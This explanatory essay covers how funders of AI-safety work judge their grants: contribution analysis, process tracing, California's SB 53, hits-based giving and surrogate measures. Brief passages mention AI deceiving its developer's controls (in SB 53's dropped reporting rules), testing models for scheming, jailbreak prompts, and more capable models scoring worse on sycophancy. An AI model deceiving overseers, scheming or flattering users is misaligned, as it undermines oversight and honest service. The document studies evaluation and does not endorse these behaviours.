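John Mayne, who had worked with Canada's auditor-general, developed contribution analysis, a method for building and testing the case that a programme was one cause of an observed change. He set out its six steps in *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief from the Institutional Learning and Change (ILAC) Initiative. Here they are for an invented group that says it got an incident-reporting clause into a state's AI bill.

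1. Decide what to ask and how sure the answer must be. The evaluator asks whether the group made a difference, lists the other possible causes, and considers whether a group of that size could plausibly have mattered.
2. Write down the theory of change with its assumptions and risks. The group briefs a senator's staff, they use its draft, and the senator defends the clause in committee. One risk is that the staff already have a draft from somebody else.
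3. Gather existing evidence on whether each step happened, whether the assumptions hold, and who else was pushing for the clause.
4. Assemble the "contribution story" and look for its weakest links. Perhaps everyone agrees that the briefings took place, but nobody knows who wrote the clause.
5. Collect new evidence on those links, for example by interviewing the people who drafted the bill.
6. Revise the story, and return to step 4 if it is still weak.

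Mayne would accept the group's claim if its theory is reasonable, the group did what it planned, the expected steps followed, and the evaluator has either ruled out the other influences or acknowledged how much they contributed.

Evaluators used the method to ask whether two forestry research centres had improved forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. According to BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, they interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed most to national management standards and to the criteria that timber companies must meet for certification. That conclusion is much more specific than a claim that the centres helped forests, and people who know the standards can dispute it.

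The method doesn't measure how much a programme contributed. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide to evaluating advocacy with it, advises against using it for questions about return on investment. A funder therefore can't use it to learn which of two campaigns achieved more per dollar.

Evaluators also apply contribution analysis unevenly. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that its own staff underused the method or used it inconsistently, and in 2025 it brought experienced practitioners together to write *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*. The practitioners recommend explaining how the change happened before asking what part the programme played. This is sensible because an evaluator who starts with the grantee will tend to overstate its role.

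The guidance also calls for evaluators to keep revising their theory as evidence comes in, instead of treating it as a hypothesis to test. That helps them notice causes they hadn't thought of. But anyone who can revise a theory as often as they like will eventually find one that fits the evidence, so a funder should also want some evidence that could have counted against the theory.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

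Political scientists deal with this problem using a method called process tracing. For each piece of evidence, they ask how likely they would be to find it if the group caused the clause, and how likely if it didn't. They sort the evidence into four kinds of test according to the answers.

In the table below, the evaluator starts with a 0.3 probability that the group caused the clause. All the figures are invented.

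| Test and example | Chance of finding it if the group caused the clause | Chance if it didn't | New probability if found | New probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: the group met the senator's staff that spring | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop: the group's draft is older than the clause | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun: an aide's email asks the group for wording to paste into the bill | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
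| Doubly decisive: a complete drafting file names the group as the source | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. If the group wrote its draft after the clause appeared, the clause can't have come from the draft, but an earlier draft is weak evidence because plenty of groups will have one. Smoking-gun evidence, such as the email, would almost settle the matter, but most aides don't write such emails, so failing to find one barely weakens the claim. Doubly decisive evidence is rare in politics, and evaluators usually have to combine several weaker pieces.

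Suppose the evaluator finds that the clause matches the group's draft nearly word for word. There was a 0.6 chance of a match if the group caused the clause, and a 0.05 chance if it didn't. Bayes' rule, which tells us how far to change a belief in the light of new evidence, gives:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 0.84

A match is 12 times as likely if the group caused the clause than if it didn't, so finding one greatly raises the probability that the group caused it. If the texts had differed, that probability would have fallen to 0.15.

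The 0.05, the chance of a match without the group's help, is the estimate that most needs checking. It could be 0.2 if the clause uses stock phrases that any lawyer might choose, and the result would then drop to 0.56. An unusual threshold or a copied typo is far better evidence than a sentence about "reasonable care". Wang (2026) makes a similar point about process tracing in general, treating an outcome's details as evidence of its cause.

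Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014) combines the two methods and tries them on a teaching programme meant to improve girls' results at school. It describes the change as a move from "assessing impact" to "assessing confidence". A related method, contribution tracing, also requires evaluators to state how confident they are. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes how it was used to evaluate a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

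The 0.84 is the probability that the group caused the clause, not a measure of how much the clause matters. An evaluator could be 99% sure that a group had changed a law and still think the change was trivial.

### When several groups use the same words

Advocacy groups often work in coalitions and share their drafts. Suppose two other groups sent the senator the same text as our group. Before comparing the clause with that text, the evaluator gives our group a 0.3 chance of having caused the clause, each of the other two 0.2, and some outside cause 0.3. The clause has a 0.6 chance of matching the text if any of the three groups caused it, and a 0.05 chance otherwise.

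| Who caused the clause | Before the match | After the match |
|---|---|---|
| Our group | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| The other two groups together | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Somebody else | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The probability that the clause came from the coalition is now 0.97, but the probability that our group was responsible has risen only to 0.41, instead of 0.84. Someone who funds all three groups has therefore learned much more than someone who funds only ours. To tell which group was responsible, the evaluator needs evidence that differs between the groups, such as which one the aide telephoned.

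This calculation assumes that exactly one group caused the clause, which may be false. In a 2019 addendum to his guide to process tracing, Collier (2011) stressed that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. The senator might have listened only because all three groups agreed, in which case each was necessary. Or any one of them might have been enough, so the clause would have gone in without our group. The documents could look the same in both cases, but the grant made a difference only in the first.

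### How evaluators judge advocacy

Evaluators of advocacy depend heavily on interviews with legislators, officials and their staff, who know things that no document records but also have reasons to be polite. Suppose an aide would say "they were very helpful" 90% of the time if the group had caused the clause and 60% of the time if it hadn't. Hearing this would raise the probability that the group caused the clause from 0.3 to only 0.39. If five aides said it independently, the probability would reach 0.76, but if all five were repeating one story from the office, it would stay at 0.39. A hostile lobbyist's complaint that the group ruined the bill is stronger evidence, because the lobbyist has no reason to flatter the group.

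Another common method is outcome harvesting, which the evaluator Ricardo Wilson-Grau developed with colleagues. Evaluators start with changes in what people or institutions do, rather than with a plan or a list of targets, and work backwards to find out whether the programme contributed. They then ask knowledgeable outsiders to confirm or dispute each account. This suits policy work, where the most useful result may be one that nobody planned. But a harvest includes only changes that happened, so a group that succeeded in three of four attempts can look the same as one that succeeded in three of fifty. A funder who wants to compare them must also ask about failed attempts.

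Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubt that any such method can judge a single campaign. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), they compare two American campaigns that reached Congress at about the same time, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had spent more than a decade building coalitions, persuading the public and winning over businesses. In 2010 Congress passed the health law, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They write that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck".

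Their other objection is that opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show public support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it. An evaluator who traces a victory to a particular tactic may therefore recommend one that no longer works. Laws can also be undone after they pass, as the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was over the following years, so an evaluation that ends when a bill passes may end too early.

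Teles and Schmitt advise funders to evaluate the advocates instead, over many years. A good organisation notices when politics shifts, changes its tactics and earns the trust of the people who make decisions. To judge this, grant officers should read its work and know the people in its field. Teles and Schmitt compare the grant officer to an intelligence analyst, who pieces together a picture from sources that are all incomplete and sometimes dishonest.

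This is good advice for a funder who plans to support a group for a decade, but skill is hard to see in a short record. Suppose an excellent group wins one campaign in five and a mediocre one wins one in ten. After ten campaigns, the excellent group has an 11% chance of having won nothing, and the mediocre group has a 65% chance of having won at least once. Reputation doesn't fully solve this problem. Teles and Schmitt themselves warn that rivals for the same money judge each other too harshly, that friends are too generous, and that all advocates have reason to exaggerate their importance.

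Funders still have to trace how particular results came about, because a list of ten victories is evidence of a group's skill only if the group contributed to some of them.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 53 shows how hard it is in practice to trace how a result came about. The law requires incident reporting, and it requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

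| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| September 29, 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it and names experts to help develop safeguards |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| June 2025 | The expert working group publishes its final report |
| July 2025 | Wiener adds transparency rules to SB 53, and an Assembly committee adds outside audits from 2030 |
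| September 2025 | Legislators remove the audits and pass the bill, and Newsom signs it |

Several people have claimed some of the credit. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office says the law builds on the report Newsom had asked for. The experts who led the working group said the law moves California towards the principles in their report. On the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's office had already argued that the debate over that bill had "dramatically advanced" AI safety internationally.

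Encode, a youth-led nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 53 and was a main force behind a letter of support from more than 20 organisations. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, says in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* that the group worked with Wiener and Newsom on the law. Astral Codex Ten traces part of the story further back, to a woman who pitched the issue to Wiener and heard a few months later that he had taken it to heart.

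All of them could be right, since a law can have many causes. The documents support some of the links better than others.

The first link runs from SB 1047 to the working group. Governor Newsom's office announced the experts in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) on the day he vetoed the bill. He had objected that the bill didn't rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, so the bill and the working group are probably connected. But Newsom also wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that state agencies were already studying AI's threats to critical infrastructure under an order he had issued in 2023. He might have asked for expert advice even without the bill, though probably later.

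There is also good evidence that the working group influenced SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. When Encode announced the July amendments, it also said that they drew on the group's work (Encode AI, 2025).

But the ideas may originally have been Wiener's. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* calls it surprising that the principles in the group's draft report so closely resembled the bill Newsom had vetoed, especially as one of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against that bill. SB 1047 may have influenced the experts, or the bill and the report may both have drawn on ideas already common in the field. If the ideas were Wiener's, the report's main contribution may have been political,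 because it gave Newsom a version he could sign.

The evidence on the sponsors is weaker. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a Senate floor analysis, lists Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as the bill's "source". At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Wiener introduced witnesses from the first two as sponsors. This is a hoop test, and the groups pass it. If their names had been missing, we would doubt that they played a central part. But the legislature would have listed them even if they hadn't changed a single vote, so the listing doesn't show that the law depended on them.

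Others had influence too. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Anthropic gave technical help and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. KQED reported that Anthropic was also the first large AI company to endorse the bill. A Project Liberty newsletter suggests that a failed attempt in Washington to ban state AI safety laws also contributed, by uniting state legislators in defence of their powers.

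The bill's opponents left the clearest traces. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed the kinds of incident that developers must report. The July version had required developers to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt, and deception to get around a developer's controls even if it didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

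The committee's explanation is close to a smoking gun, because it gives both the cuts and the reason for them. It explains much of why SB 53 requires so few reports of near misses. The groups that lobbied hardest against the bill may not be solely responsible for the cuts, since Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous attempt.

A funder who had paid for Encode's work could reasonably conclude that the group took part in making the law. It is much less clear whether California would have passed it without Encode. Wiener had carried a stricter bill the year before and had the support of two other sponsors, an expert report and an AI company. To learn more, an evaluator would need the dated drafts and emails from Wiener's office, and frank interviews with the staff who advised Newsom to sign. It would be particularly useful to know whether the sponsors saved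 any provision that opponents had tried to remove, because that would show they made a difference the others hadn't.

### What the law changed

Even a complete account of how SB 53 passed would cover only part of the path from a grant to a lower risk of extinction. The next step is compliance. Mission Local reported that, after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, told a meeting it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. The governor's office replied that the law was designed to be updated.

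An evaluator could read the published safety plans and check whether companies follow them. It would be harder to show that SB 53 caused the companies' behavior. Senator Scott Wiener's office describes the law as writing companies' voluntary commitments into law, so a company that publishes a plan may only be doing what it had already promised. The law would still matter if it stopped the company from quietly abandoning that promise later.

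Mayne says evaluators can sometimes stop partway along the chain. In ILAC's example of a vaccination programme, they may only need to confirm that people received the vaccine, because earlier programmes have shown that it makes them immune. Funders have no comparable research on safety plans or incident reports, so even if they proved that a grant produced SB 53, they would still have to rely on argument to claim that the law made anyone safer.

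## The case for trusting judgement and accepting many failures

Every method so far relies on judgement at some point. Some grantmakers therefore concentrate on judging well. They study a field closely, back the people and ideas they find most promising, and expect many of those grants to fail.

### Why demanding proof can screen out the best grants

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky called this approach hits-based giving. He compared two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise does nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so Karnofsky saw no reason to prefer the safe one. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

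Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for the early research that led to the contraceptive pill. He chose these cases for the size of their effects and left open whether the effects were good.

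Caution can reduce the good a funder expects to do. Suppose a funder can afford 50 grants. Fifty proven projects would do 2 units of good each, or 100 in total. Fifty unproven projects would each have a 4% chance of doing 100 units and otherwise do nothing, so their expected total is 200. If the funder demands strong evidence in advance, it will reject all the unproven projects and give up half the expected good. Funding them instead carries a 13% risk (0.96⁵⁰) that all fifty fail.

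Evidence is also expensive to gather, so it exists mainly for ideas that other people have already explored and funded. Seeking consensus usually leads to reasonable choices but rarely to extraordinary ones. Karnofsky worried that staff would avoid good grants because they were hard to justify in writing. In his ideal case, a trusted specialist is excited about somebody whose unusual approach few others appreciate. He still expected the specialist to know the field deeply, consider how much harm the project could do, and find out whether other funders had turned it down for good reasons.

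This is a strong argument against requiring proof, but Karnofsky's comparison with venture capital works less well for extinction risk. Investors eventually learn which companies made money, whereas a funder trying to prevent extinction could back fifty projects that all failed and still believe that two had succeeded.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which updates the 2016 essay, is more cautious. The organisation suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to favour safer grants. It doesn't fund a project if staff aren't sure what success would look like. Its examples of hits are a protein-design laboratory whose leader won a Nobel Prize, a movement for building more homes, and campaigns against cages for hens. All three have visible results, and none is about extinction. The update also lists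 disappointments, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, when most of the proposed government money never came.

### Three ways to use judgement

The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in early-stage projects, rated applications by averaging its managers' scores on a scale from −5 to +5. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, one manager investigated and scored each application, and others could add scores. The funding threshold had been between 2.0 and 2.5, but was 2.9 in August 2023, when money was short. In the year to March 2023, the fund approved 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of about $35,000.

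Managers didn't all use the scale in the same way. One gave projects that seemed slightly harmful a low positive score, so that more confident colleagues could override it. Another gave such projects a negative score and offered to change the score. If two colleagues had scored a project +5 and +4, a +1 from the third manager would bring the average to 3.3 and the project would be funded, while a −1 would bring the average to 2.7 and it would not be funded.

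The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, doesn't require its advisers to agree. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve "recommenders" estimated how much good each extra dollar given to each applicant would do, then discussed and revised their estimates. Tallinn made similar estimates of how much money to entrust to each recommender, and software used all these estimates to calculate grants totaling $34 million.

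This process lets a few enthusiastic recommenders get a project funded. Recommenders proposed $516,000 for Encode, the youth-led group that co-sponsored California's SB 53. Three recommenders on one track accounted for $504,000 of that, and the six on the main track added the other $12,000. Those six may have thought less of Encode, or may have seen that others had already covered its needs.

Manifund, a charity that runs a funding website, goes furthest in trusting individual judgement. It gives experts, called regrantors, their own budgets and lets each of them make grants alone. Manifund (2025) argues that this encourages more speculative grants than a committee would make, and that money can arrive within a week. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025.

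### Coefficient Giving speeds up

Much larger grants are now made almost as quickly. In 2016, Karnofsky and the funder's co-founder Cari Tuna both had to approve every grant. By 2026, a typical AI or biosecurity grant at Coefficient Giving needed active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Staff had also shortened their investigations. The $10 million grant that took twelve days will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

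Coefficient Giving argues for hurrying mainly because AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and because new donors may soon have far more money than existing organisations can use. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving considers a dollar today worth more than a dollar in two years.

Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. Those conditions concern inputs, so Resolution could receive the full amount without making AI any safer. Resolution would also count learning why alignment is hard as a useful result, which is sensible for research but makes failure harder to recognise.

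### What the Timaeus grant is worth

Funders offer histories like Resolution's as evidence of good judgement. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to a six-month project on how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. The project grew into a research group called Timaeus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 that autumn, Coefficient Giving added $3.5 million in 2025, and in June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution.

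Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the first grant, of $143,000, as if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. This 53-fold return would make the grant worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's whole regranting programme has cost.

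The comparison is sensitive to its assumptions. If we count only the $108 million base grant, the first grant is worth about $5.15 million, slightly less than the programme cost. On the full $160 million, the claim also fails if Timaeus deserves less than 14% of the credit. More seriously, investors pay for a share of future profits, whereas Resolution's $160 million is money it will spend. The calculation would show the same 53-fold return even if all the research it funded were useless.

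Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), also written for Manifund, gives a more modest account. He thinks Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, and credits the grant with helping it start several months sooner. But Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland told him that public support from respected regrantors probably played a significant role in securing money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

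If Hoogland is right, the regrantors' choice influenced later funders. The early grant therefore achieved more, but the later grants are weaker evidence that the regrantors chose well. If the later funders ignored the regrantors, their approval is better evidence of Timaeus's quality, but Manifund can claim less credit for the later funding. The papers Timaeus has published are more useful evidence, because other researchers can check them without knowing who paid for the work.

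### When funders confirm one another

A second funder's approval counts as a second opinion only if that funder had its own reasons for approving. In AI safety, the major funders share a lot of money and advice. Open Philanthropy had historically supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 to let funders choose grants together, listed among its first funders the Long-Term Future Fund, Tallinn, and Dustin Moskovitz, who has given over a billion dollars through Coefficient Giving.

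Two of the platform's evaluators, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, were also Survival and Flourishing Fund recommenders in 2025. A third, Caleb Parikh, led the Long-Term Future Fund. The platform imported applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. This saves applicants work but means the same people see the same proposals.

Suppose a project will lower extinction risk only if its team does good research and that kind of research helps. There is a 50% chance that the team does good research and, if it does, a 20% chance that this kind of research helps. A funder approves a good team 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, so one approval doubles the odds that the team is good. All the funders already believe that this kind of research helps.

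| Who has approved the project | Chance that the team is good | Chance that the project lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 50% | 10% |
| Three funders who all follow one adviser | 67% | 13% |
| Three funders who judge the team separately | 89% | 18% |
| Any number of such funders | At most 100% | At most 20% |

Separate funders can correct each other's mistakes about people, but when they all share an assumption, their agreement isn't evidence that it's true. Approval from someone who began by doubting the assumption would be much better evidence. Tallinn partly allows for this by choosing recommenders with different worldviews. Their discussions may also catch errors, though afterwards the twelve recommenders' opinions are no longer independent. A funder could keep the scores from before the discussion to see how much the recommenders agreed at first.

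Personal ties make the problem worse. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and that asking them not to advise him would mean losing some of the opinions he valued most. He promised to disclose such ties and seek out critics. His approach is reasonable in a small field where the people who know most also know each other, but it makes evidence from outside that circle more important to outsiders.

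### Successes without the failures

To raise money for another round of regranting, Manifund (2026) wrote that "a few successes can prove the value of our program". Here are some of the successes it lists besides Timaeus.

| Grant | Amount | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Long, research on AI consciousness | $7,200 | He founded an organisation that has raised over $2 million |
| Joseph Bloom, independent research | $25,000 | He released a widely used software library and now works at the UK's AI Security Institute |
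| A test of AI models' hazardous knowledge | $190,000 | It became the standard test in its subfield |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming | $335,000 | It grew from eight people to about forty |

Widespread use of a test or a library is better evidence than growth or fundraising, because users have to find it helpful. Manifund is right that one large enough success can make up for any number of grants that achieve nothing. But some grants may do harm, and a list of successes leaves those out. Richardson worries that a $200,000 grant for a new test of AI abilities may have helped companies build more capable models. He lists it as one of three grants that were poor fits for regranting, though Manifund's editor adds that these weren't necessarily bad grants.

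In 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund offered its alumni as evidence of its impact. It suggested thinking of people you respect in AI safety and searching for their names together with the fund's. This search will turn up successes even if the grants made no difference. Suppose 5% of both successful and unsuccessful applications came from people who became prominent. The search could find about 13 people from the 263 successful applications, but it would miss about 31 from the 615 unsuccessful ones.

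A fairer comparison would use the change in the fund's threshold. An application with an average score of 2.7 would have passed in June 2023 but failed that August, mainly because the fund had less money. Someone could compare the later careers of applicants with similar scores before and after the change. It helps that scores are most precise near the threshold, but the numbers would be small, and some rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere. The comparison would measure only the effect on careers, and only for applicants near the threshold, who may not include the biggest successes.

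### Why funders seldom look back

*How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of Open Philanthropy's record after the 2016 essay. Whoever did that study would have to define a hit and review the failures too. A manager at the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund, admitted that he normally made no specific forecasts of what grants would achieve, because defining the outcomes was "hard and scary". He preferred to recognise success when he saw it. Coefficient Giving now has its investigators forecast a grant's chances and track the results, so it can check the accuracy of forecasts about observable outcomes.

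A Long-Term Future Fund manager agreed that the fund should publish more reviews of its past grants. It had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results. He also said that progress reports on the fund's speculative advocacy grants had rarely been encouraging, and that its notable advocacy grants were private.

Cost is an obstacle to reviewing small grants. If a careful review costs $5,000, reviewing all 263 grants would cost $1.3 million, about 14% of the money given. Reviewing 30 chosen at random would cost $150,000, or less than 2%, and would give a fair estimate of how often grants fail. But if one grant in fifty is a hit, a sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none, so the fund would also need to look for hits separately.

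Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a grantee's name, but a fund can still include private grants in its totals. Urgency is a weaker reason to skip a review, since a funder can approve a grant in twelve days and review it a year later. The review would still take staff time, which Coefficient Giving calls the main limit on its work.

Reviews matter more because grantmakers leave. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers are stepping back and don't want a new team to inherit the name. It describes the fund's record as "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". Unless those people write down which grants failed and why, their successors will have to learn this for themselves.

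EA Funds, which housed the fund, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The new team expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and promises quarterly reports that count private grants in the totals. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) schedules an outside evaluation for early 2027. By then the fund will have been making grants for only a few months, so the evaluators can examine its reasoning but will have very few results to compare it with.

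## Do milestones and safety metrics move with the risk?

An evaluator who reviews a fund's grants after a year or two will mostly find milestones, such as papers published, laws passed and better scores on safety tests. These milestones are evidence of lower risk only if reaching them tends to reduce the risk. Medical researchers face the same problem with blood tests and scans, but they can check these proxies against later deaths.

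### How medicine tests a proxy

A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and several years. Researchers would rather measure something that changes sooner, so they look for a surrogate, which is a proxy they have tested to see whether a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on deaths.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. Prentice's main condition is that once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict the outcome. If the outcome is death:

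P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

The treatment's whole effect on death must therefore pass through the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns the standard into four checks:

1. The treatment improves the outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
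4. The treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant once researchers adjust for the surrogate.

Few proxies are likely to meet Prentice's condition exactly, because drugs often act on the body in several ways. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A proxy can also pass the fourth check without meeting the condition, because a small trial may miss an effect that remains.

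### The heart drugs that raised deaths

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra, early beats. Some drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they also save lives, as seemed reasonable to expect.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried up to three drugs on each of 2,309 patients and found a drug that suppressed the extra beats for 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned each of those 1,727 to take that drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already passed the milestone. Here are the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

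| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat, and cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 | 22 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them. The investigators stopped this part of the trial.

Extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But a damaged heart could cause both the extra beats and the deaths, and suppressing the beats would not repair that damage. The drugs also did harm in some other way that the investigators couldn't explain at the time. Less serious side effects were equally common in both groups, so they didn't reveal the danger.

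A doctor without a placebo group would probably have missed the harm. About 8% of the patients on the drugs died, which wouldn't have seemed unusual so soon after a heart attack, and the patients' heart recordings would have looked better than before. A funder of AI safety is in a similar position. Better test scores could even increase the danger, for example by making a company confident enough to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

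### Combining several early results

Economists have a less demanding method. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early results into a surrogate index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines this index as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-run outcomes and background facts about the people involved.

Here is an invented example with a single early result. Old records show that people who have a job 18 months after losing their last one go on to work 70% of the following years, while people who don't have one work 30%. A new training programme raises the share with a job at 18 months from 40% to 50%. The index is then:

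- **With the programme:** 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%
- **Without it:** 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The programme should therefore raise long-run employment by four percentage points, and researchers can estimate this without waiting years. A real index would also use earnings, hours and employment at several dates.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, people in the programme must be comparable to those outside it, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early results must capture the programme's whole effect, as Prentice required, though this is more plausible for many early results together than for one. Third, early results must predict the final outcome in the same way for the new group as for people in the old records. If the programme found people temporary jobs that soon ended, the four-point estimate would be too high.

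Athey and her colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California. They found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, which they could check because the nine years had already passed.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a similar check in business. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Using the obvious proxy, revenue in the first one to six months, to decide which customers to target did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing. Both proxies looked sensible in advance, and it took the 18-month figures to learn which one worked.

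### Why neither check works for extinction

Three of the four Prentice checks need data on the outcome, so a funder trying to prevent extinction can do only the second, which is to test whether the grant moved the milestone.

Fitting the surrogate index requires past records in which the outcome sometimes happened and sometimes didn't. A statistician could list every past year with its treaties, safety papers and test scores, but the extinction column would contain only zeros. An index fitted to those records would predict zero whatever the milestones were, so the estimated effect of every grant would also be zero, even if some grants had changed the risk. The column would be the same whether a treaty had halved the risk or doubled it.

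Funders can still use these methods to test whether a metric predicts an earlier outcome that can be observed. For example, AI developers could check whether a model's scores on tests before release predict how often it misbehaves afterwards. If they do, the scores are a surrogate for misbehaviour, but this wouldn't show that they are a surrogate for catastrophe.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

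Researchers measure AI safety largely with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether these benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. Their term "safetywashing" means presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which captured about 71% of the variation, became each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, zero means the rankings are unrelated, and −100% means the order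 is reversed.

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with general ability is hard to distinguish from another ability test. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used to study how people can supervise advanced AI | 88.8% |
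| ETHICS | The model knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
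| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked ability. On the last two in the table, more capable models did much worse.

The formula for a safety metric can matter as much as its subject. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which forecasting tournaments also use, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When they measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 20.1%. The results differ because the Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right. A model can therefore improve its Brier score without becoming better calibrated.

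Ren and colleagues warn that researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work. A grantee who promised a higher TruthfulQA score could probably deliver it by switching to a larger model. The funder would record a success, but the larger model might also know more about making weapons.

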